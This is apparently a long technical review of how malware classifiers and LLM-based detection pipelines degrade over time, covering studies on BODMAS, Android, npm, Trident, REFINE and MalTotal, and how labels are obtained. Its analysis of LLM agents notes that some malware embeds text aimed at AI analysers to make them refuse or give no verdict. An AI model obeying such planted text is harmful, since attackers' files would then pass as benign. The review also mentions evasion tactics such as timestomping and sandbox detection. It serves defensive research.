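For nine months the classifier missed less than 5% of the malware from known families. The miss rate then more than doubled in one month and reached 15.3% by the end of the twelve months. A team that tested the classifier after half a year would have concluded that it did not need updating. The average recall over the full period, 93.6%, would also have caused little concern.

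New families were harder to detect than known ones in almost every month. In October 2019 the classifier missed half of the files from new families, but these files were so rare that this hardly affected the total. The exception was July 2020, when it missed 11.1% of the malware from known families and only 7.5% from new ones. A classifier can therefore find some new families familiar, because they resemble malware from the training data.

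Most of the loss in this test came from known families that had changed. If the miss rate on known families had stayed at 3.6%, the classifier would have missed about 7.2% of all malware in September 2020 instead of 17.1%. If known families had changed as they did but new families had kept their October share and miss rate, it would have missed about 16.5%. The test covers only one year and a small training set (4,307 malicious and 7,006 benign files). A vendor that trains on millions of files has data on more families and more variants of each, so its proportions may be quite different.

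Saul and colleagues give the example of fynloski, a malware family that first appeared in BODMAS in January 2020. The classifier missed one of its files, giving it a score of 0.36 against a threshold of 0.983. In a sandbox, the file did several things that older families in the training data also did, but the classifier could not use this behavior because it reads only static features. Malware authors can change many static features unintentionally by releasing an update, or deliberately by adding code that does nothing.

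Haque and colleagues compared the features of the only ten families that appear in every year of LAMDA up to 2024. They measured how much each family changed from one year to the next using Jaccard similarity, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Six of the ten, including the adware family airpush, remained fairly stable. Three others changed abruptly, especially around 2017 and 2018, close to the first sharp drop in detection. The timing suggests a connection, but these ten families are a small part of a collection with 1,380 families and more than 150,000 malicious apps that belong to no named family.

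In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that represent an app as a map of which functions call which. These classifiers sort apps into four kinds of malware and one benign group, with over 94% accuracy on a standard benchmark. Accuracy dropped by up to 45% on what Tran and colleagues call unseen variants of known families. Their "families" are broad categories such as adware, and their "variants" are groups such as airpush, which Haque and colleagues count as a family. By the usual definition, the test apps came from new families in a familiar category, so the result is better evidence about new families than about changes in old ones. Tran and colleagues also built a harder test from unfamiliar categories. They wanted to add a time-ordered test, but their source had too few suitable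 apps.

The remedy for decay depends on its cause. When a known malware family changes, analysts can often recognise the new version by comparing it with earlier ones, and a modest number of fresh samples may be enough to correct the classifier. When a family is new, someone has to discover it first. A team can't tell these cases apart from monthly recall alone, so it also has to record the family of each missed file, where that can be identified.

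### Malware that became simpler

Contrary to how people often picture drift, attackers became less sophisticated in a study of npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages of reusable code. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 variants of ten detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign packages. The study kept each tool's settings fixed and compared its detection rate for malware published in different years, so any change in a tool's rate came from the malware.

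| Tool | Basis of the verdict | Share of malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Packj (static mode) | Any use of 56 sensitive functions | Above 97% in every period |
| SAP (decision tree) | 140 statistical features | 87% in 2021, 39% in 2023 |
| ProfMal | Graph of the package's behaviour | 90% in 2021, 66% in 2023 |
| Cerebro | BERT, an older language model, trained on sequences of behaviour | 77% in 2022, 27% in 2024–2025 |
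| GENIE | Fixed queries that trace where data goes | Between 4% and 72%, depending on the period |

Guo and colleagues explain that SAP, which was trained on 102 malicious packages, learned to associate malware with signs of concealment, such as encoded text that looks random. Among malicious packages published up to 2020, 19.3% used encoding to hide their contents, but by 2022 the share was only 2.9%. The average number of calls to sensitive functions per malicious package also fell, from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023.

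Some later malicious packages contain almost no code to analyse. In 2024 and 2025, 12.6% of the malware used only one or two sensitive functions, up from 5.1% in 2021, and about half of these packages only ran a single shell command. That command can download the harmful code from the attacker's server, but a legitimate package might run a similar command to build itself during installation. Guo and colleagues think attackers had little reason to hide their code because npm does not scan packages before publication.

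Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence" and contrast it with concept drift. If drift means any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, convergence is one form of it, in which the features of malware become more like those of benign software. When a malicious and a benign package have the same values for all 140 features, no classifier that uses only these features can classify both correctly. Retraining on fresh labels would then help less than it does when malware changes but remains distinct from benign software, and the developers would need different features.

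SAP's detection rate partly recovered in 2024 and 2025, again without an update. More attackers had begun to misuse installation scripts, which npm runs automatically when a developer installs a package, and SAP already had a feature for these scripts. As with the Android classifiers from 2019 to 2022, the malware had moved back towards patterns the tool could recognise.

A tool with a stable detection rate is not necessarily a good one. Packj in its static mode kept catching new malware because it flagged nearly everything, including more than 6,200 of the 7,288 benign packages (about 85%). All the benign packages in the study were current versions of popular packages, so the results don't show whether the tools' false positive rates changed over the years.

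The npm results are also not a strict time-ordered test. The tools date from 2023 to 2026, and their developers could have trained or tuned them on some of the older packages, which would inflate the early detection rates. This possible overlap also complicates the results for GuardDog, a rule-based tool whose detection rate dipped and then rose to 91%. Guo and colleagues credit the rise to rule updates, but they ran the tool with fixed settings throughout, so the comparison cannot show the effect of an update. The rate may have risen because rules written in 2024 suit malware from that year.

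### Weaknesses in the evidence

Every time-ordered test depends on knowing when a file first appeared, and for Windows programs this is often uncertain. A program's header records when its author compiled it, but malware authors can falsify this time, which is called timestomping. Ponte and colleagues therefore looked for independent dates. Only 33% of their later test files were on VirusTotal, and few of those had a date for when the file was first seen in use. Most of the remaining dates were for when someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal. In 45% of cases this was after the collection's creator had gathered the file, so the date was certainly too late. They went back to the header times and removed the ones that were clearly impossible.

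Wrong dates can make decay look smaller or larger than it is. If a 2017 file is dated 2021, recognising it counts as detecting recent malware even though it resembles the training data, so the decay looks smaller. Random errors move files between periods, which blurs sudden drops and could cause some of the fluctuations that Ponte and colleagues observed. Android researchers have an advantage because AndroZoo attaches a date to each app. BODMAS records when each file first appeared.

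Most studies also leave out the files that are hardest to label. Kan et al. and Haque et al. count an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flag it and as benign if none do. They discard apps with one to three detections, which made up about 9% of AndroZoo when Kan et al. built their collection. For the EMBER files, Kan et al. required at least 40 detections. They exclude doubtful labels because a wrong label would make a correct verdict count as an error. But malware that few products recognise is likely to be difficult for the classifier as well. If a classifier catches 95% of clear cases and 50% of ambiguous ones, and 10% of malware is ambiguous, its true recall is 90.5%, but its measured recall is 95%. If malware released after training contains more ambiguous cases, the test will also understate the decline.

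Guo and colleagues relied on experts instead. Three specialists reviewed 7,787 package versions that existing collections and security advisories listed as malicious, and removed 1,367 of them, more than a sixth, as false positives. The review took about 287 hours of expert time. The labels may still favour packages that GuardDog and OSSGadget, two of the tested tools, can detect, because the specialists used both tools to find the suspicious parts of each package.

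Much of the evidence is old. The apps in the 2024 study by Kan and colleagues end in 2018, BODMAS ends in 2020, and the PDF files are from 2012. Ponte and colleagues published in 2026 but trained on files from 2017 or earlier, although a newer version of EMBER was available. One reason is that processing large datasets takes a long time. Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of AndroZoo would take their machines almost three years. Another is that copyright often prevents researchers from sharing benign programs, and VirusTotal limits how many files they can look up. LAMDA and the npm collection, which both extend into 2025, are the main exceptions, but neither covers Windows. The older results establish that classifiers decay, but a team cannot use them to tell how fast a Windows classifier trained today will decay.

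Nobody has yet shown whether AI-written malware makes classifiers decay faster. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found that only 12 had appeared on computers the company protects, while about 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. McBroom concludes that AI changes how malicious code is written but not how it runs, which is better for tools that watch a program's behaviour than for static classifiers, whose features depend on how the code is written.

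## What ages in an agent pipeline, and what tests on later samples show

A conventional classifier ages as a whole, because all its parameters come from one round of training. In an agent pipeline, the language model's training data may end in early 2025, while the instructions date from last month and the threat feed from this morning. Any of these parts can cause a wrong verdict, and a newer model won't fix an error caused by the feed.

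### Five parts with different dates

Gemini 3, the model behind Trident, has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and GPT-4.1-mini has a cutoff of June 2024. A model can still recognise newer malware that behaves like older malware, for example by collecting passwords and sending them to a server. The cutoff matters most when the verdict depends on a particular fact. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anoularjs, an npm package that contacts the address hits.dwyl.com but sends no sensitive data. GPT-4o-mini judged it benign because nothing in the code looked harmful. IntelGuard, the paper's detector, flagged it because it could look up reports on an earlier campaign that had used the same address. A model has no such knowledge of a campaign that starts after its cutoff, and it can't recognise an imitation of a package that became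 popular after that date.

Many pipelines call a vendor-hosted model, and the vendor decides how long it stays available. Google ended access to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview while Saul and colleagues were still experimenting with it, so they finished with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. The two versions have the same knowledge cutoff, but a successor can still give different verdicts.

*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing only the model in a pipeline. Its detector, MalTotal, extracts the code around sensitive operations in a software package and passes it to a language model to judge. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Gemini 3 Pro raised recall on JavaScript packages from 88.9% to 91.3% but lowered precision from 93.3% to 78.7%. The comparison may favour DeepSeek-V3, because Zhao and colleagues used it in the pilot study that shaped their design. But an operator whose vendor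 switches models also has a pipeline designed around the old one.

Written instructions contain assumptions about what is normal. An instruction to ignore a certain backup program when it reads stored passwords works until the company switches to a different one or an attacker copies the program's name. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) automatically tuned the instructions of an alert-triage agent. To limit this problem, its prompt for generating instructions forbids preset lists of trusted vendors and domains and requires every exception to state when it applies.

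How well instructions work also depends on the model. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models with five styles of prompt. In the largest improvement, switching from a prompt with a few worked examples to one with none raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.74. The test had only ten malicious files, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but instructions that suit one model may well work badly for its successor.

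Tools can fail without an error message. A threat feed that has stopped updating still responds to queries, and a log search returns nothing if a software update has renamed the field it searches. An agent may then treat the empty result as evidence that an alert is harmless. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed the logs of a four-day attack and had five types of agent investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. When the agents' searches returned no records, four of the five types dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

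Nothing in that test was out of date, so it shows how a stale tool could cause misses but not how often this happens. Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, whereas the other agents missed at least 40.4%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18% that belonged to the attack.

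Finally, the organisation's standard for which alerts deserve attention changes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, analysts at first escalate an alert that contains a known sign of attack, but they can safely dismiss an identical alert once the company blocks the threat at the edge of its network. In the notation of concept drift, P(y | x) has changed while x has stayed the same. No language model could learn this change from public texts, however recent its cutoff.

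Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) showed that some malware now carries text aimed at AI analysers, so a pipeline should not count a refusal or a missing answer as a benign verdict. A model's content restrictions can also stop it from answering. When Saul and colleagues asked Gemini to classify 1,000 sandbox reports, it gave no verdict on three for this reason, and all three came from malware.

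### Trident: rules instead of direct verdicts

Gemini's direct verdicts had a recall of 96.2% but also flagged 8.8% of the benign files, so Saul and colleagues had the model write detection rules instead. A program can check such rules against labelled files before anyone relies on them.

They gave Gemini the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious files from September 2019 or earlier, and it wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour. A program kept a rule only if it passed five checks:

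- It had valid syntax.
- It matched the file it came from.
- It matched none of 7,006 benign files from the same period.
- It produced errors on fewer than 10% of the files.
- It finished within five minutes.

This left 8,648 rules, which a clustering program sorted by similarity into 2,396 groups, many with only one member. A file that matches no rule counts as benign, and a file that matches rules from more than six groups counts as malicious. If a file matches rules from one to six groups, Gemini classifies it from the sandbox report.

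Trident, the complete system, takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini's direct verdict and the static classifier that decayed on BODMAS in the previous section. To save money, it calls Gemini only when the rules and the static classifier disagree. The table gives average results on the BODMAS files.

| System | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
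| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 0.964 |
| Rules, with Gemini for doubtful files | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

In the running example of 100,000 files a month, Trident's rates would give 964 true alarms and about 30 false ones, compared with 8,712 false alarms from Gemini's direct verdicts.

Trident's F1 started and ended the year at 0.975, while the static classifier's fell from 0.975 to 0.91. In September 2020, the static classifier missed 15.3% of the malware from known families, while the rules with Gemini's help missed 3.4%. Saul and colleagues say the rules stayed stable because malicious techniques, such as surviving a restart, change more slowly than static features.

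During the first eight months, the rules' F1 was one or two points lower than the static classifier's. The malware they missed mostly had sparse sandbox reports, because the program had crashed or had probably detected the sandbox and hidden its behaviour. If more malware evaded the sandbox, the rules would perform worse even though the behaviour they describe was still common.

Another problem is that the test is time-ordered only for the static classifier, which saw nothing from after September 2019 in training. Gemini wrote its rules from the same training files, but its training data runs to January 2025, so it may have read analyses of the malware that appeared in the test months. A company in 2019 could not have had such a model. The steady F1 therefore does not show that a language model's rules stay good after the model's training cutoff.

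### Trident's test on files from 2026

Saul and colleagues recognised this problem and collected nearly 5,000 malicious files first seen in 2026, about a year or more after Gemini's cutoff. They used the lists of MalwareBazaar, a public malware archive, to pick files in turn from 520 families so that the sample was varied. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview wrote new rules from 4,307 of the files, and the program filtered the rules with the same five checks. On the remaining 589 files, the rules had a recall of 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on BODMAS.

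With 589 files, chance can move the measured recall by about two points either way, so the two results are practically the same. This is good evidence that Gemini's success on BODMAS did not come from remembering those files. It is not evidence about ageing, because the rules and the test files both date from 2026. The researchers also picked files in turn from each family, so most test files probably had relatives among the files Gemini used to write the rules.

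The experiment has no new benign files either. MalwareBazaar lists only malware, so Saul and colleagues filtered the new rules with the old benign files and did not measure a false positive rate for 2026. Some of the rules could match behaviour that has since become normal in legitimate software. Measuring ageing would require running the rules from the 2019 files on 2026 malware and current benign programs.

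### Project Ire: newer files that were also harder

Microsoft tested Project Ire on two very different collections.

| | Windows drivers | "Hard-target" files |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public database of drivers that attackers use, and Windows Update | Files awaiting manual review at Microsoft |
| Date | Not restricted to files from after the cutoff | After the language models' training cutoff |
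| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The second test had nearly 4,000 files. Its three rates imply that a little over half were malicious, so Ire must have passed roughly 1,600 malicious files as benign.

Recall fell from 0.83 to 0.26, but the later files were ones that no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify at the time, so the fall is not evidence of decay. That selection excluded new files that were easy to recognise, which makes the test weak evidence of Ire's recall on ordinary new malware. The drivers may have been unusually easy, because the database of malicious drivers is public and the language models may have read about some of them in training.

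Two further tests would separate the effects of the files' difficulty and their age. If Ire's recall were also about 0.26 on hard files from before the cutoff, difficulty would explain the result. If its recall on those files were much higher, age would matter. A test on ordinary files from after the cutoff would show how Ire performs on typical new malware. Without such tests, 0.26 is a fair estimate only for Ire's task in Microsoft's second test, which was to classify files that Microsoft's other tools had failed to classify. Microsoft's project page for Ire gives only the driver results, which are less informative about this task.

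### REFINE: instructions tuned on old alerts

Chen and colleagues directly studied how instructions age. They used alerts from a large company's security operations centre and treated the analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss them as the correct labels. For each of four alert types, they tuned an agent on 100 alerts and tested it on 150 from a strictly later period. The agent used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

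The tuning method, REFINE, first has a language model write instructions from all 100 alerts. The agent tries these instructions on small batches weighted toward alerts it got wrong. A language model then reads the agent's reasoning and rewrites the instructions. The software keeps a rewrite only if recall on the batch improves, or stays the same while accuracy improves. Finally, REFINE picks the most accurate version among those that caught every threat in the tuning set. If no version caught them all, the alerts go to human analysts.

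The table compares REFINE with an untuned agent and with GEPA and ACE, two other methods that automatically improve an agent's instructions but do not require perfect recall. Each cell gives recall on the tuning alerts, then on the later alerts, averaged over three runs.

| Type of alert | Threats, tuning and later | Untuned agent | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 50, 66 | 0.987 → 0.977 | 0.867 → 0.847 | 0.927 → 0.843 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
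| Suspicious programs on a computer | 40, 60 | 0.813 → 0.773 | 0.803 → 0.490 | 0.992 → 0.580 | 1.000 → 0.807 |
| Access to stored credentials | 8, 19 | 0.920 → 0.827 | 0.793 → 0.490 | 0.958 → 0.917 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 9, 5 | 0.890 → 1.000 | 0.813 → 0.933 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

REFINE kept its perfect recall for three types of alert. Its recall for suspicious programs dropped to 0.807, so the agent dismissed about 12 of the 60 real threats. The agent dismissed roughly 80 of the later alerts in total, so about one in seven of its dismissals was wrong. That share would be lower in daily work, because Chen and colleagues included as many real threats as they could find. ACE, which looked almost perfect on the tuning alerts, dismissed about 25 of the 60 threats.

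Even when REFINE kept its recall, it could become less useful. On alerts about stored credentials, it caught all 19 later threats, but its accuracy fell from 0.907 on the tuning set to 0.537 on the later alerts. By these figures, the share of harmless alerts it closed fell from about 90% to 47%, and the rest went to analysts. This failure is safer than missing threats and easier to notice, because analysts see their workload grow.

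### Drift, or overfitting to 100 alerts

A method that rewrites instructions until they fit 100 alerts may overfit to peculiarities of those alerts. Its performance would then drop on any other sample, even one from the same week. The remedy for overfitting is more or better tuning data, while drift requires newer data.

The untuned agent is a rough control because it never saw the tuning alerts and so cannot have overfitted to them. Its recall on suspicious programs fell only from 0.813 to 0.773, a drop that chance could easily explain with samples of 40 and 60 threats. The later alerts were therefore not much harder in general, yet ACE lost 41 points on them and REFINE lost 19. The untuned agent also caught more of the later threats than ACE or GEPA, so tuning had made those agents worse.

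ACE's case looks largely like overfitting. Its instructions for this type of alert grew to about 42,000 tokens (word fragments), more than 400 for each of the 100 alerts. To check whether ACE had picked the wrong version of its instructions, Chen and colleagues selected the most accurate version among those with perfect recall on the tuning alerts. Its recall on the later alerts was 0.575.

The control has limits, however, because real drift could produce the same pattern of results. An untuned agent doesn't use the company's own standards, so a change in those standards would hardly affect it, while a tuned agent would keep applying the old ones and make more mistakes.

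The alerts about stored credentials provide more direct evidence of drift. The same detection rule produced most of the alerts in both periods, but 87.7% of the harmless later alerts came from programs that did not appear in the tuning set. Chen and colleagues identify these as new security products and applications newly introduced by employees. REFINE's agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from programs in the tuning set, but only 47.4% of those from other programs. Some of these other programs may not have been new to the company, since the tuning set contained only 100 alerts and a larger one might have included them.

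The two sets also differ because Chen and colleagues removed redundant alerts from the tuning set and added older threats to it, but did neither for the later set. Some of the threat counts are also very small. An agent that catches all of 8 threats could still have a true miss rate of up to about 30%, and the uncertainty is greater here because REFINE chose its instructions for their success on those same 8 threats.

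A second sample of 100 alerts from the earlier period, kept out of the tuning, would have largely explained why REFINE's recall dropped. Recall of about 0.8 on that sample would have meant overfitting, while recall close to 1.0 would have meant that the later period was different. The results show that instructions with a perfect score on recent alerts can miss a fifth of the threats in a later period, but they don't show how much of that is due to the passage of time.

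### The re-tuning loop

Chen and colleagues expect instructions to go out of date and describe a procedure for renewing them:

1. While the agent closes alerts on its own, analysts check a sample of the closed ones.
2. If the sample contains a single real threat, re-tuning starts immediately.
3. The system also monitors the agent's accuracy, or the share of alerts it closes. A significant drop, such as one of more than two standard deviations from the recent baseline, starts re-tuning as well.
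4. The system draws a new tuning set from the latest records and discards the old one, so that outdated decisions do not carry over.
5. REFINE writes new instructions from scratch and tunes them as before. If no version catches every threat in the new set, analysts take over the alerts.

Chen and colleagues did not test this loop. They tuned once per type of alert and tested once on later alerts, so it is unknown how quickly either trigger would respond or whether new instructions would restore the lost recall.

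Their own figures raise doubts about the accuracy trigger. For suspicious programs, REFINE's accuracy rose slightly, from 0.763 on the tuning alerts to 0.777 on the later ones. The agent began to miss a fifth of the threats, but it also dismissed more of the harmless alerts, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The operator would then have to find the problem through the sampled checks, and the chance of finding it depends on how many alerts are checked. If one in 500 closed alerts is a real threat, a random check of 200 finds at least one about a third of the time. An operator who finds none could easily conclude that the instructions still work.

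Analysts decided every alert before the agent was introduced, but many of the latest records are the agent's own closures. If these enter the new tuning set without review, the agent's misses will corrupt its new instructions, as happens with classifiers that learn from their own verdicts. The system would need to tune only on decisions that a person made independently, and these include few of the alerts that the agent closed.

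Discarding old alerts prevents the agent from following outdated standards, but the latest period may contain very few threats of a given type. The later set for contact with an attacker's server contained only five threats. Instructions that catch all five could easily miss a kind of attack that was common a year ago and comes back.

### Malicious packages from after the cutoff

Detectors of malicious software packages allow a more direct test of the knowledge cutoff, because registries record when each package appeared. Many studies do not run this test. Ryan and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the training data of their 13 models may have included the public test packages, which would inflate the scores.

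Zhao and colleagues compared MalTotal's performance on packages from before May 2024 and on 260 malicious packages from after January 2025, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Both models in this test, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, were released before the later packages appeared.

| Model and language | Recall, older packages | Recall, newer packages | Precision, older | Precision, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
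| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 96.9% | 92.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o, Python | 97.0% | 91.0% | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o, JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% | 94.3% | 88.0% |

F1 was lower on the newer packages in all four comparisons, by between 0.2 and 4.7 points. Zhao and colleagues consider this an acceptable loss, and the detector clearly still works. But a small drop in recall can mean a large increase in missed malware. With GPT-4o, the share of Python malware that MalTotal missed tripled, from 3% to 9%. Since there are only 130 malicious packages per language, chance can shift each of the newer recall figures by four or five points, and recall on JavaScript rose with DeepSeek-V3. The older scores may be too high because the models memorized some packages, or the newer malware may be harder to detect, and this comparison can't separate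 the two explanations.

Guo and colleagues ran a larger test with IntelGuard. For each suspicious piece of code, the detector searches a library of malicious examples and expert explanations that a language model extracted from threat reports, and gives GPT-4.1-mini the closest matches. The test used 959 malicious Python packages from after January 2025, at least half a year past the model's cutoff. Recall was 98.75%, compared with 98.50% on the original test set, so the model evidently did not need to have seen these packages before.

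IntelGuard's precision fell from 99.49% to 97.83%. The published scores are only consistent with a test set of about 1,000 benign packages, of which IntelGuard wrongly flagged about 21, compared with 5 of 1,000 in the original test. The false positive rate therefore rose from 0.5% to about 2%, which would matter a great deal in a registry where nearly all packages are harmless. Guo and colleagues do not describe the benign packages in this test, and Zhao and colleagues mention only malicious packages in their later sample. Without knowing when the benign packages appeared, one can't say whether the detectors misclassify new legitimate software more often.

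IntelGuard also shows how much a pipeline can depend on outside information. Without the library, GPT-4o-mini was 96.99% accurate on the ordinary Python packages, compared with 99.00% for IntelGuard. On packages with deliberately scrambled code, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 52.82% and IntelGuard's was 96.50%. Guo and colleagues did not test what happens if nobody updates the library for a year.

Both teams also scanned live software. Between July and October 2025, IntelGuard found 54 previously unreported malicious packages on PyPI, the main Python package registry. MalTotal scanned about 120,000 GitHub repositories that had shown suspicious signs of popularity and flagged 1,553 of them. Human reviewers confirmed 564 of those as malicious, rejected 502 as false alarms and set aside 487 that were openly labelled as security research or similar.

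These scans show that the detectors can find malware nobody had reported, and they give a more realistic picture of false alarms than a balanced test set does. They do not measure recall, because nobody checked the repositories and packages that the detectors did not flag.

### What one later snapshot can establish

Public malware collections and the reports about them are probably in the training data of most large models, so a model may merely remember its test set. A test on samples from after the cutoff can refute this suspicion, because a model that relied on memory would show a collapse in recall on later packages. Recall did not collapse for MalTotal, IntelGuard or Trident's rules.

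One such test cannot give a rate of decay. GPT-4o's six-point loss of recall on Python packages cannot be converted into points per year, because part of the loss may come from the model having memorised packages in the older set. Decay can also be sudden. A single test of the static classifier on the first nine months of BODMAS would not have predicted the sharp rise in misses that followed.

Also, only some parts of the pipeline were old in each experiment. In Trident's test on files from 2026, the model was older than the malware but the rules were new. In REFINE's test, the instructions were older than the alerts, but their tuning had ended at most one period earlier. None of these experiments covers a pipeline that has run unchanged for a year, in which the model, the instructions and perhaps the library are all old and their effects may add up.

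Tools can make an agent look better in such tests than it would have been in practice. If researchers replay an old alert and the agent looks up an address in today's threat feed, it may find a warning written after the alert came in. REFINE's agent could query threat intelligence and search the web, so later information may have raised its scores. A faithful replay needs a copy of each feed as it was on the day of the alert.

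To measure ageing properly, a team would freeze the whole pipeline, including its model version, instructions and feeds, and run it on each month's new malicious and benign items. It could then renew one part at a time to see which renewal restores the lost recall. This requires correct labels every month and a model that remains available. If a vendor withdraws the model partway through, the next result mixes the effect of the new model with that of the new malware. The team can separate the two effects only if it runs both models on the same recent items before the old one disappears. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues chose such models because the company's alert data could not leave its premises, but the choice also lets anyone with a copy run exactly the same version a year later.

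## Getting trustworthy labels for fresh samples

Measuring a classifier or an agent pipeline month by month requires recent files with correct labels. The labels can come from antivirus products, sandboxes, expert analysts or the decisions a security team records in its daily work, and each source has different kinds of errors.

### Where labels come from

The easiest label to get is a count of antivirus detections. The antivirus products on VirusTotal often disagree, so the user has to decide how many detections make a file malicious. New malware often gets no detections, and products can flag harmless files. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, made 80 harmless programs with tools that scramble code to hinder analysis. Several products that other researchers had picked as especially trustworthy, including Symantec's, flagged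 many of them.

The votes are not independent either. Some groups of products give nearly identical verdicts, so five matching votes may amount to one or two opinions. Joyce and colleagues therefore required detections from five products not known to be related, for example through one company licensing another's scanner.

A sandbox bases its label on what a program does, which helps when the code is disguised. It mislabels programs that reveal little when run, as was the case with most of the malware that Trident's rules missed. Sandboxes also have limited capacity, and Alam and colleagues note that the daily volume of files creates long queues.

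Expert reverse engineering is the most reliable source of labels and the scarcest. *DRMD* (2025) compares an estimated upper bound of 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day with the roughly 80 samples an average company can review. The figure of 80 is only a rough guide, because the paper *DRMD* cites for it, *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015), used 80 reviews a day as the budget for simulated reviewers.

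Using analysts' daily decisions as labels takes no extra work, but these decisions cover only flagged files and may repeat an automated system's recommendation. They also reflect whether an alert needs action, which can differ from whether the file is malicious. For example, an analyst can rightly dismiss an alert about a malicious file that the company already blocks.

### Vote rules and the files they drop

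Kan and colleagues labeled Android apps benign if they had no detections and malicious if they had four or more, and dropped the rest. A single detection is often a false alarm, but a higher threshold misses real malware. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends four detections as a compromise. But of the 115 papers Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 counted a single detection as enough and 15 required five or more.

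The choice of threshold changes the measured score, as *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) shows with apps from 2012 to 2015. Benign apps were those with no detections. The table gives the results for Drebin.

| Detections required for "malicious" | Apps dropped | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 73.1% | 22.7% |
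| 2 | 1 detection | 86.0% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 1 to 3 detections | 91.4% | 13.1% |
| 6 | 1 to 5 detections | 92.3% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 1 to 6 detections | 95.3% | 4.3% |

Drebin's recall is 22 points higher when the doubtful apps are left out. The low score in the first row is partly due to wrong labels, since some apps with one detection are harmless and Drebin was right to pass them. In a second scan of the same collection, 2,703 of the 9,600 apps that originally had one to six detections now had at least seven, 2,613 had none, and the other 4,284 were still unclear. The apps the rule discards were therefore about as likely to turn out malicious as benign.

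Dropping files that few antivirus products flag can also hide decay. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) resampled the malware in an Android collection using lower detection thresholds. Over the last 18 months of the test, the average F1 over time (AUT) was 0.84 for the original collection, 0.79 with a threshold of four and 0.68 with a threshold of two. The classifier had degraded more on malware that few products recognised.

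A fixed threshold can go out of date. *Maat* compared several vote rules with manual labels and found that the rules' accuracy fluctuated within four months in 2019, especially on recently developed apps.

A team can at least report how much the dropped files could affect recall. Suppose that in one month the vote rule identifies 1,000 malicious files and drops another 100 files, and that the classifier flagged 950 of the malicious files and 40 of the dropped ones. Recall is 95% if all the dropped files are harmless and 90% (990 of 1,100) if they are all malicious.

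### How long antivirus labels take to settle

Miller and colleagues studied 1.1 million Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. At least eight months after the collection ended, they rescanned files that had fewer than ten detections, then counted a file as malicious if at least four of 32 products detected it. Of the files scanned more than once, 29.6% had gained five or more detections by the last scan, while 0.25% had lost that many.

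Their counts also show how unreliable an early "benign" label is. Of the 68,086 programs that had no detections when they first appeared, 6,873 (about 10%) later turned out to be malicious. People had chosen to submit these files to VirusTotal, so the share in a company's ordinary traffic is probably lower.

Early "malicious" labels are much more reliable than early "benign" ones. Haque and colleagues compared old and current detection counts for 44,383 malicious Android apps from 2013. The count had risen for 40,436 of them, and only 24 had lost all their detections. Thus, most errors in early labels are malware labelled as benign.

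Estimates of the waiting time vary. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows files every day for more than a year and found that the verdicts of individual products rarely settle. After 50 days, only about 9% of the files had verdicts that no product later changed. More than half of the changes were glitches that reversed the next day. A user can filter these out by scanning on three consecutive days.

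Labels based on a vote rule were much steadier. With a threshold of one detection, 41.6% of the files changed label during the year, compared with 3.1% with a threshold of two. About half of the files had no detections on the first day, and the counts imply that at most 6% of these ever reached two. That is lower than the 10% in Miller and colleagues' data, which are older and come from a different sample. But a steady label can still be wrong, since a malicious file that every product misses for a year stays labeled "benign" the whole time.

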